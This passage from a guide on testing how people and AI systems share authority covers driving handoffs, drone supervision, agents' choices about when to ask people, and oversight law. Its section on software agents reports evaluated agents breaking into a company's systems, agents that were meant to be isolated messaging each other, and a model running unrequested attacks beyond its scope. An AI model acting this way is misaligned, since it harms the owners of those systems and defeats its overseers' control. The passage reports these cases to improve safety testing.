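The new rules leave more of the test design to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the forum's meetings, the draft relies less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use. The companion regulation also requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer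 will probably have to justify its own time limit for a handoff, which makes the distribution of takeover times more important.

In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the text, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. According to one proposal, the text doesn't clearly define when a handoff begun by the system starts, and an advance notice telling the user to get ready should not count as the start. Testers need this settled because two laboratories could otherwise time the same handoff and get results that differ by the length of the notice.

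Other proposals concern the quality of the handoff. The system would reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. To count as "suitably engaged", the user would have to be looking at the relevant places, be physically able to reach the controls, and have responded appropriately to the transfer. If these proposals succeed, a test would have to include drivers who take over badly, to see whether the system helps them in time.

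The UK has raised a more basic problem with Regulation 185, in which it found requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A traceability record should reveal such gaps.

### Cases that tests often omit

Some failures raise no alert. The system can detect the simulated fault in the table above, but a misaligned camera might let the car drift towards the edge of its lane while the dashboard shows no problem. Testers can reproduce this in a simulator and measure how far the car drifts before the driver corrects it. How they judge the result depends on who is responsible for noticing the drift. Under Regulation 157, the driver may be watching a film, so the manufacturer can't rely on her to notice. Driver assistance systems come under different UN rules and, according to the copy on EUR-Lex, perform only part of the driving.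 Their drivers have to supervise, so testers should count both the drivers who notice the fault and those who never do.

Requests can arrive together because they have the same cause. Suppose one remote operator looks after a fleet of driverless shuttles, and fog makes five of them request help at once. If each request takes her a minute, the fifth shuttle waits four minutes before she starts on it. Sending requests at random intervals would rarely reproduce this, so testers should introduce the fog itself and check that the shuttles' fallback remains safe for the whole wait. Regulation 157 has a similar gap for faults. The approval authority must test the response to a fault in at least one unit, but the rules exclude checks on several units failing at once, so manufacturers who consider that plausible have to test it themselves.

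Handing control back to the car can go wrong too. Under Regulation 157, the system may start only if several conditions hold, including that the driver is belted in and available, the road is suitable and the system has found no relevant fault. If the driver presses the button when one condition isn't met, the car must show her that the system is unavailable. If she has already looked down at her phone, nobody is driving. Testers can make one condition fail without telling her, let her press the button and time how long she takes to realise that she still has control. For transfers from the car to the user, the September proposals would prevent the system from starting a transfer just because the user asks for one. A system designed to work without a fallback user would first have to assess the user as available to drive.

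Some systems don't distinguish between a partner who refuses a request and one who doesn't answer. A car under Regulation 157, for example, gives the driver no way to decline a request to take over, so it repeats its warning and eventually stops. That is acceptable if stopping is safe. But if a search-drone operator refuses a request to descend, the drone should resume its search at once. Testers should include both explicit refusal and silence, and check whether the system repeats a request that someone has just refused.

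Remote helpers may also fail to answer. The UK has suggested that regulators consider new requirements for what an automated vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Testers could cut the connection at different moments, including after the helper has answered but before the vehicle receives the answer.

### Letting either partner propose a change

A car under Regulation 157 requests a handoff because it has to. In other teams, the division of work can change because another member would do the task better at that moment, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. This makes testing harder because testers have to judge whether a handoff was worth proposing as well as whether it succeeded.

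*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight simulator built to study such changes. Participants flew a fighter mission with ground targets, refuelling and missile defences. They had no assistance in one condition and could switch on a simple autopilot in another. In the third, an AI system recommended taking over, and the pilot accepted or rejected the recommendation.

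In the pilot study, average performance was 64 per cent without assistance, 81 per cent with the autopilot and 89 per cent with the AI. In the same order, missed strikes fell from 33 per cent to 12.5 per cent and 8 per cent, and reported workload fell from 14.4 to 13.4 and 12.6 on a 20-point scale.

These averages don't show that the AI chose good moments to take over. When it took over, the AI could guide the aircraft to the next goal, while the autopilot only held altitude and heading, so the pilots may have done better because the automation did more. The AI condition also came last in each round's list, after two others with the same mission scenario, so practice could explain part of the gain. To isolate the effect of the recommendations, testers could give both groups the same automation, give only one group recommendations, and vary the order of the conditions.

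The published averages also leave out how often pilots accepted a recommendation. Paul and colleagues suggest transition warnings and the percentage of takeovers as further metrics. Testers should also measure acceptance of good and bad recommendations separately, since a pilot who accepts 90 per cent of all recommendations may be working well with the AI or not checking it.

### When should a software agent involve a person?

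A software agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, faces a similar choice between continuing by itself and handing a decision to a person. Counting handoffs isn't enough to test this choice, since an agent might hand off decisions often either because people have something to contribute or because it can't do the work.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. An agent and a person each controlled one figure in a 25-cell maze, and the team aimed to get either figure to the target in as few turns as possible. At each turn the agent could move its own figure or ask the person to move, with or without suggesting a direction. The agent had a full description of the maze, but the person saw only the area around their own figure.

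The researchers first tested four language models alone on 50 mazes each. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ completed all of them and Qwen 3.8 27B all but one, but Command R completed only 22 per cent. Then each model played 120 games with human partners. In a third of the games the agent's route was two moves shorter than the person's, in a third the routes were equal, and in a third the person's route was two moves shorter. The first decision in each game shows both kinds of error:

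| Model | Involved the person although its own route was shorter | Involved the person when the routes were equal | Didn't involve the person although the person's route was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 57.5% |

Across all its games, Command R involved the person in 42.5 per cent of first decisions, compared with 27.5 per cent for GPT 5.6 Sol. Command R's requests had little to do with who was better placed, so its higher rate does not show that it was the more cooperative partner.

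A test that recorded only the final result would also have missed errors. GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B completed every game within the ten turns allowed, including those in which they made the error of starting alone although the person was closer.

All four human players were authors of the paper, so the results describe these games and can't be generalized to other people. The maze also leaves out much of what makes asking difficult. Asking took one turn, the same as acting, so there was no extra penalty for interrupting someone. The agent had enough information to work out who was closer, whereas an agent at work often needs a person because it lacks information or permission. Li and colleagues also cite Collaborative Gym, a framework for evaluating initiative and control, as well as task outcomes, in agents that work with people. A test report that names Collaborative Gym doesn't by itself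 show that the testers checked for both errors.

### Testing for needless and late questions

To find both errors, testers need some tasks in which the person's answer should change what the agent does and others in which it shouldn't. Suppose an agent tidies a company's customer records. In one version of a task, two records have the same name and address but different dates of birth, and only an employee can tell whether they belong to one customer. In the other version, the dates match and the company's rules allow the agent to merge the records. The agent should ask in the first version and merge the records without asking in the second. An agent that always asks, or never asks, will fail one version of each task.

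The acceptable balance between unnecessary and missed questions depends on how much harm each does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks need a person. Agent A asks in all 50 and in 300 others, while agent B asks in 40 of the 50 and in 10 others. If each question takes an employee two minutes, A's questions take 700 minutes and B's take 100. But B has also made ten decisions that it should have referred to someone. If each takes an hour to repair, B also takes up 700 minutes in total, so A saves time overall only if repairs take longer than that. The ConOps should therefore state how much harm a missed question does, or at least which mistakes the company can't repair.

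This calculation assumes that the employee reads every question with equal care. Six in seven of A's questions are unnecessary, so she may start approving them without reading them. Testers should include some proposals she should reject, and place them late in a long session.

Asking the right question too late is a separate failure. In the customer records example, the conflict might be visible at step 3, and the agent might delete the duplicate at step 8. A question at step 9 doesn't help, and one at step 7 helps only if the agent waits for the answer or the employee replies before the deletion. Testers should record when the agent first had enough information to see the problem, when it asked, and when it took the first action it couldn't undo. The employee's whole response has to fit between the question and that action, just as the driver had to finish responding before the car reached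 the roadworks.

Testers should also vary how the employee responds. The employee might reply after an hour, refuse to decide, or answer a different question. For each case, the ConOps should specify whether the agent leaves the records alone, moves on to other customers, or asks somebody else. If it moves on, the testers have to check that its later work doesn't depend on the unapproved merge.

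## How is the division of authority tested?

An agent that asks an employee for permission at the right moment might still act before she replies, and she might approve something she should have refused. Testers of any division of authority therefore need to check whether the AI stays within its authority, whether the person can use hers, and whether she uses it correctly.

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Under the search-drone ConOps, a drone needs the operator's approval to descend below 60 m. Drones that never do so without approval stay within their authority, even if the operator approves every request without looking. An operator with good judgement still can't use her authority properly if her screen doesn't show what lies below the drone.

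Testers should give the drone a reason to descend, because otherwise passing a test of this rule proves little. For example, they could set adrift an object that the drone can identify from 40 m but not from 60 m, and tell the operator to stay silent. They should also check that the drone stays within the limits of an approval. If the operator approves a descent to 40 m over one object, the drone shouldn't go down to 30 m or treat the approval as covering the next object.

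The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that developers often build autonomous systems without robust internal logic for sharing authority with people. One method it recommends is runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors the AI and intervenes when something goes wrong. Testers can send forbidden commands directly to the monitor, thousands of times if necessary, instead of waiting for the AI to issue one. They still have to check that the monitor enforces the right rules. The limits on the XQ-58A drone, for example, would have allowed dangerous combinations of permitted commands.

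### Tests for a human in, on and out of the loop

The guidebook recommends a different test focus for each arrangement. The search drones need all three kinds of test because the operator's involvement varies by decision.

| Arrangement | What the guidebook tells testers to examine | Search-drone example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations and lets people make informed decisions | The operator approves or refuses a descent |
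| On the loop | Whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether they respond effectively | A drone replans its route while she supervises |
| Out of the loop | Whether the system works reliably and decides accurately without intervention, within the intent of the person who commanded it | A drone loses its radio link and climbs to its holding height |

With a human on the loop, the result depends on both the system and the person. Suppose a drone raises an alert for 90 per cent of its bad routes, and the operator responds correctly to 90 per cent of those alerts. Together they deal with 81 per cent of the bad routes, plus any that she notices without an alert. Testers should therefore include bad routes for which the drone raises no alert, because otherwise they would measure only how well she responds to alerts.

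The guidebook notes that tests with a person in or on the loop often need simulated or controlled conditions, while a system that works alone may need more realistic and changeable ones. This makes sense for safety and cost, but controlled conditions can make people seem to perform better than they would in real use. The guidebook acknowledges that its methods assume predictable human responses, which may not hold under stress, and it advises testers to allow for stress, workload and fatigue. It also recommends more than questionnaires about users' impressions. An operator may report feeling in control of four drones even though one flew a bad route for three minutes before she noticed.

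### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on authority over autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

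The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't clarify what "appropriate levels" means. Testers can't derive a pass mark from the phrase, so the ConOps has to specify which judgements people make, and when. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, target type and mission length, and then let the system find the targets. A test of her judgement would have to examine those choices and the information she had at the time.

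Other parts of the directive are easier to test. The interface must make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The system must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Testers could move a simulated target out of the permitted area halfway through an engagement and fail the system if it continues without the operator's input.

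Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. One exemption covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that leave little time to react or come in large numbers, provided an operator supervises the system and the targets are objects, not people. These systems skip the senior review but still need testing. The supervision condition deserves attention because the exemption relies on the operator when she has the least time to intervene.

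The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update to the directive within 90 days and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's client alert, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No updated text appears to be public, so testers should check for one before they rely on the 2023 wording.

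NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that was approved in April 2026. The revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It calls the current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates the action. The autonomy guidebook instead uses the phrase to mean that a person approves the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Testing that assurance would require specifying which decisions are critical and whether the person initiates the action, approves it or only monitors it.

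### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers civilian systems that the act classes as high-risk. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so Article 14 doesn't generally demand that a person approve each output. It names five things that the person in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't prescribe tests for them, but each one suggests some:

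| What the person must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Introduce a fault without warning and record whether she notices |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output | Compare her mistakes when the output is wrong with her mistakes on the same cases without it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a score means for the case in front of her |
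| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Supply a wrong output, and time how long she takes to undo its effects |
| Stop the system safely | Press the stop button at different stages of a task and check the state the system ends in |

Awareness of over-reliance is the hardest of these to judge, because an employee could explain the problem correctly in a questionnaire and still accept a wrong recommendation soon afterwards. The test in the table measures the employee's behaviour, which is closer to the article's purpose of preventing harm.

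Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each verifier accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 4 per cent. If the second verifier sees the first one's answer and always follows it, both accept 20 per cent, so the second check catches no further false matches. Testers should measure how many false matches the pair accepts together, under the conditions in which they will work.

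These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a European air-defence battery would not fall under Article 14.

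### A minute to stop a missile

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

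Formally, people could prevent a launch. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

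In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, described the way crews operated Patriot as largely automatic and called for more operator involvement and control.

This arrangement would have passed a test that checked only whether the crew could stop a launch, because the controls allowed it. A better test would give the crew the radios and staffing they will have in the field, show them a false missile as convincing as the Tornado was, and record whether they hold fire. It should also simulate real attacks, because the crew believed a missile was heading for a radar like theirs, and a crew that always waited would sometimes be killed.

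Testers can also vary how long crews have to decide. If crews with two minutes fire on far fewer friendly aircraft than crews with one, the extra minute is worth designing for. If they do no better, the errors are more likely to come from missing information or their training, and a longer delay would only expose them to real missiles. Either result would be more useful to ConOps writers than a statement that the crew has a veto.

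### How many drones can one operator supervise?

An operator can also run out of time because several systems need her at once. Researchers at Brigham Young University, including Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, developed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Suppose a search drone can fly for 360 seconds between requests, and each request takes the operator 90 seconds. The formula gives 360 ÷ 90 + 1 = 5 drones. While one drone flies by itself, the operator has time to help four others for 90 seconds each before the first needs her again.

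The estimate works only if the requests arrive one at a time. If fog makes all five drones request help at once, as with the driverless shuttles, the formula still gives five, but the last drone waits six minutes for her attention.

Even without a common cause, some requests overlap by chance. A standard queueing model estimates the effect. It assumes that neglect times average 360 seconds and interaction times 90 seconds, that both follow exponential distributions, and that the operator answers requests in order.

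| Drones | Requests that wait more than 20 seconds for her attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | 62% |

If the coastguard wants her to answer nine in ten requests within 20 seconds, she can't handle even two of these drones. With five, the average wait is nearly two minutes, though she is idle about a fifth of the time. A manager who saw only that idle time might give her a sixth drone. The coastguard would do better to reduce the number of requests or design drones that can safely wait longer.

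People also need time to remember what each drone was doing, and they may not notice at once that one needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added such delays to a simulation of one operator with several uncrewed aircraft. The number of aircraft she could manage fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because she lost track of the situation. The simulated aircraft were identical and independent, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to the coastguard. But it suggests that testers shouldn't just measure interaction time with one drone and multiply by the number of drones.

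Fan-out also leaves out unrequested supervision. The operator may override any drone's route at any time, but she can only notice a bad route if she is watching it. A test of how many drones she can supervise should therefore include bad routes as well as requests, and count how many of the bad routes she corrects in time.

### Seeded errors

To find out whether a person uses her authority correctly, testers need cases where they know the right answer. In a seeded-error test, they insert known AI errors among correct outputs without telling her which are which. They then count how many errors she catches and how many correct outputs she overrides.

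Suppose two operators each review 200 drone reports, of which 20 are wrong. If one of them rejects all 200, that operator catches every error but also rejects 180 correct reports. Testers therefore need to count both the wrong reports and the correct reports that each operator rejects.

| | Errors caught, of 20 | Errors missed | Correct reports wrongly overridden, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 18 | 2 | 36 |
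| Operator B | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Operator A misses four fewer errors than B but overrides 34 more correct reports. Her way of working is better only if a missed error does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a wrongful override. The coastguard would prefer A if a missed error means leaving someone in the water and a wrongful override wastes two minutes of searching, but it might prefer B if overrides send drones away from real survivors.

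The errors have to resemble those the AI actually makes. Testers can collect them from earlier runs of the AI alone, in which they have already identified the wrong outputs. Invented errors tend to be too obvious. If the AI reported a lighthouse as a life raft, an operator who was paying attention would notice, even if she couldn't tell a raft from an upturned hull in poor light.

The frequency of errors also affects how many of them people catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred outputs and testers make it wrong once in five, they will probably overestimate how many errors people catch at work. Keeping errors rare makes the test slow,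 because an operator who reviews 100 reports an hour would see only about one error an hour.

Airport security has a way around this problem. During ordinary shifts, software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was fictional. Screeners can see many of these images over a year without setting aside time for a test. The coastguard could do something similar with false reports, as long as the software withdraws each one before anyone sends a rescue crew.

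The number of errors in a test limits what a perfect score can show. If an operator's true miss rate is 5 per cent, her chance of catching all of n independent errors is 0.95 to the power n, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 errors and 4.8 per cent for 59. To show with 95 per cent confidence that her miss rate is below 5 per cent, testers therefore need her to catch all of 59 errors, or all but one of 93. An operator whose true miss rate is only 1 per cent still has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of 59, so a single miss is weak evidence against her.

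The errors must also be independent, so testers can't use 59 versions of the same mistake, and repeated runs by the same crew need separate treatment. A 5 per cent limit is not always strict enough. To show a miss rate below one in a thousand, testers would need 2,995 errors without a miss. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 war, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. A seeded-error test of realistic size can't rule out failures that rare, but it can reveal a crew that trusts almost everything on the screen.

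### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Experiments with doctors suggest that experts often accept wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

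| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms that came with bad suggestions. The study compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it doesn't show how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion.

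Training may not stop people from following incorrect AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each doctor had six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received correct recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. No untrained doctors took part, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

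Neither experiment measured what people would have done alone. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 clinicians written cases about patients with sudden breathing failure, some with AI predictions and some without. The clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate by themselves. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement from highlighting was not statistically significant.

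This result is important because explanations are often the first remedy that designers propose for over-reliance on AI. However, it applies to only one kind of explanation, and other kinds might work better. People can also trust an AI too little. In the London breast-screening study, arbitrators overruled the AI on women who had cancer. A hospital that warned its doctors only about trusting AI too much could see more of those errors.

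Testers can separate the two mistakes by asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They then count how many answers people changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. However, people who have already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice than they would at work. If the ConOps has people see the advice straight away, testers should instead compare similar groups working with and without it.

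### Software agents that exceed their authority

A software agent may have permission to read thousands of files, run programs and contact other computers, which gives it many ways to exceed its authority. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance in effect since 8 September 2026 limits such agents' authority by requiring human review and approval for AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety.

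A test of that rule needs to include critical changes that look routine, such as an edit to a date format that a safety alarm also uses. If the agent decides which changes are critical, testers have to count how many critical ones it treats as routine, since those won't go to a reviewer. They also have to seed faults in the changes that do reach a reviewer, because review only protects people if the reviewer finds the faults.

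In 2026, agents acted outside their authorised scope in both tests and incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed such cooperation.

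The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from a simulation with some safeguards off, so they don't predict how often a customer's agent would do the same. But because the rate rose from one model to the next, an organisation can't assume a newer model will respect limits that an older one respected.

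Results of this kind affected a release later in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Testers should state the permitted scope of their own agents in advance and record all attempts to leave it, whether or not they succeed. An agent that tries to open a forbidden file has exceeded its authority even if access controls stop it before it does harm. Some tasks should be impossible to finish within the scope, so that testers can see whether the agent stops and reports the problem or looks for a way around the limit. Testers should run these tasks on isolated systems and have someone outside the test check the isolation first.

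The employee's authority needs a test too. If she presses stop while the agent is halfway through a task, other agents it started may carry on, and jobs it scheduled for the night may still run. Testers can press stop at several points, wait until the next morning, and check what has changed.

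## How many people and runs does the test need?

If one employee stops a software agent in time, that shows only that it can be done. To find out how often employees would succeed, testers need several people and several runs with each. The ConOps determines much of this sample because it describes who will do the job, in what crews, for how long and under what conditions.

### Who takes part

In the search-drone ConOps, an operator and a duty officer work together, so the testers should recruit crews of two. Other clauses narrow the choice further:

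| What the ConOps specifies | What it means for the sample |
|---|---|
| The operator can fly the drones by hand and practises taking control every month | Recruit qualified pilots, including some who last practised four weeks ago |
| She works for up to two hours | Run some tests for the full two hours, with requests near the end |
| The duty officer takes over if she stops responding | Include runs in which he has to |
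| The team works by day and night | Test some crews at night, when they would normally be tired |

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), a guide for the staff who review control-room designs, similarly recommends using licensed operators who vary in experience, age and other characteristics that might affect results. It rules out people who work for the design organisation, took part in earlier evaluations or belong to crews known to be good.

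Participants should also train until their performance no longer changes much between trials, without practising the test scenarios. This suits a control room where most operators have years of experience. If the coastguard plans to put operators on duty after two days' training, it should also test some crews at that point.

### Why 120 runs can count as 32

Suppose 12 crews each complete 10 runs, and each run is a pass or a fail. The 120 results aren't independent, because a crew that communicates badly in one run will probably do so in the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

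design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per crew, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two runs by the same crew. ρ is 0 when a crew's runs are no more alike than runs by different crews, and 1 when each crew always gets the same result. With 10 runs per crew and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 120 runs carry about as much information as 32 independent ones (120 ÷ 3.7).

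If crews pass 90 per cent of the runs, 120 independent runs give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With the equivalent of 32 independent runs, the margin is about 10 points, so the true rate could be near 80 per cent.

Recruiting more crews helps much more than adding runs:

| Crews | Runs per crew | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 32 |
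| 12 | 20 | 240 | 36 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 55 |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 65 |

At a correlation of 0.3, runs from 12 crews can never be worth more than 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 independent runs, however many the crews complete. Testers rarely know the correlation in advance. The original 120 runs would be worth 63 independent runs at a correlation of 0.1, but only 22 at 0.5. A small pilot gives a rough estimate, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat higher correlation than the pilot suggests.

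The formula applies to an average across crews. Fewer crews may be enough if every crew works with both the new team and the baseline, as in the reader studies of radiology software. The number of crews needed then depends on how much the benefit varies from crew to crew.

Even a tiny correlation between cases handled by the same person matters when each person handles many. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI adviser in Kenya with 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. That is about 94 patients per officer. If the correlation between two patients of the same officer were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 1.9, and the trial would be about as precise as one with 5,000 independent patients.

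The researchers randomly assigned officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the AI, because an officer who alternated might apply what she had learned from the AI to patients in the other group. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the AI and 2.0 per cent without it. Adjusting for differences between officers and clinics reversed the direction of the difference, with the odds of failure an estimated 23 per cent lower with the AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

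### Practice and order

Crews improve during a test, and testers can mistake that improvement for an effect of the AI. Suppose practice raises the share of rafts a crew finds by 5 percentage points from the first session to the second, and the new arrangement is really 3 points better than the old one. If every crew starts with the old arrangement, the new one will look 8 points better. If half the crews start with the old arrangement and half with the new, the measured differences are 8 points and −2 points respectively, which average to the correct 3.

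This works only if practice helps equally in both orders. Crews that start with the drones might learn search patterns that also help them fly by hand, while crews that start by hand might learn less that helps them with the drones. Comparing only the first sessions avoids this problem but discards half the data and compares different people.

The NRC guide also advises against always using scenarios in the same order, such as the easy one first. With four scenarios, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each scenario once in every position and once directly after each of the others. With twelve crews, three can follow each order. The guide recommends this kind of balancing over assigning scenarios at random, which evens out differences only when there are many crews.

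### Events that are rare at sea

Suppose the hardest situation for the operator, a swimmer in view of one drone while the other three also request help, arises once in 200 hours of supervision. If testers wait for it to happen, they will see it in about one two-hour run in a hundred. If they put it in every run, it becomes a hundred times as common, and by the third run the operator is looking out for it. The visual search experiments of Wolfe and colleagues suggest that this would probably make her test results better than her performance in real use.

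The coastguard can use runs with frequent events to see what crews can do when they are alert, which is useful for comparing two screen designs. It can use long, quiet runs with a single event to see how crews respond when they aren't expecting one. Each crew can be surprised this way only once or twice, so 12 crews give about 12 results. Even if all 12 respond well, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 59 seeded errors for a limit of 5 per cent.

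Some harms are too rare for any affordable test to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. For such harms, testers have to rely on methods like STPA and on monitoring after the system enters service.

### How nuclear control rooms do it

The NRC guide describes the most complete procedure of this kind, integrated system validation. Full crews operate a simulated plant to show that the equipment, software, procedures and people work safely together. The testers must not have helped design the control room.

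The simulator has to include displays that a scenario doesn't require, because operators might look at the wrong one. It should reproduce the control room's lighting and noise, and information should reach the crew with the same delays as in the plant. Testers play the people outside the control room and follow a script for likely questions, so that every crew gets the same answers.

The applicant chooses scenarios by sampling three kinds of variation, which translate easily to the search drones:

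| What the NRC guide samples | Nuclear examples | Search-drone examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Start-up, failed displays, a loss of power | Launch, a frozen screen, a lost radio link |
| Tasks | Following a procedure, diagnosing a fault that no procedure covers, monitoring automation | Approving a descent, working out why a drone keeps circling, noticing a bad route |
| Difficulties for people | High workload, a sudden rush after a quiet spell, fatigue, noise | Four requests at once after an hour without any, at 4 a.m. |

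A single scenario can combine several of these. Unlike pairwise coverage, the method prioritizes combinations that matter for safety. The guide also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or are likely to end well.

Every measure needs a criterion and a reason for it. The reason can be an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing system, the record of many earlier systems or expert judgement. Testers must also label each measure "pass/fail" or "diagnostic" in advance. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design is accepted. Diagnostic measures help explain what went wrong.

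The guide sets no minimum number of crews. Applicants have to document the statistical and logical grounds for their conclusion, and allow a margin because crews may vary more in real operation than in the test. A simulator also leaves out some pressures, such as the guide's example of conflict between safety and production. A coastguard test likewise leaves out the pressure of a family waiting for news while the operator decides whether to take a drone out of the search.

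### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Mission results, such as how many rafts a crew finds and how long requests wait, show whether the team did its job. Three other measures can help to explain the results:

| Measure | How testers take it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
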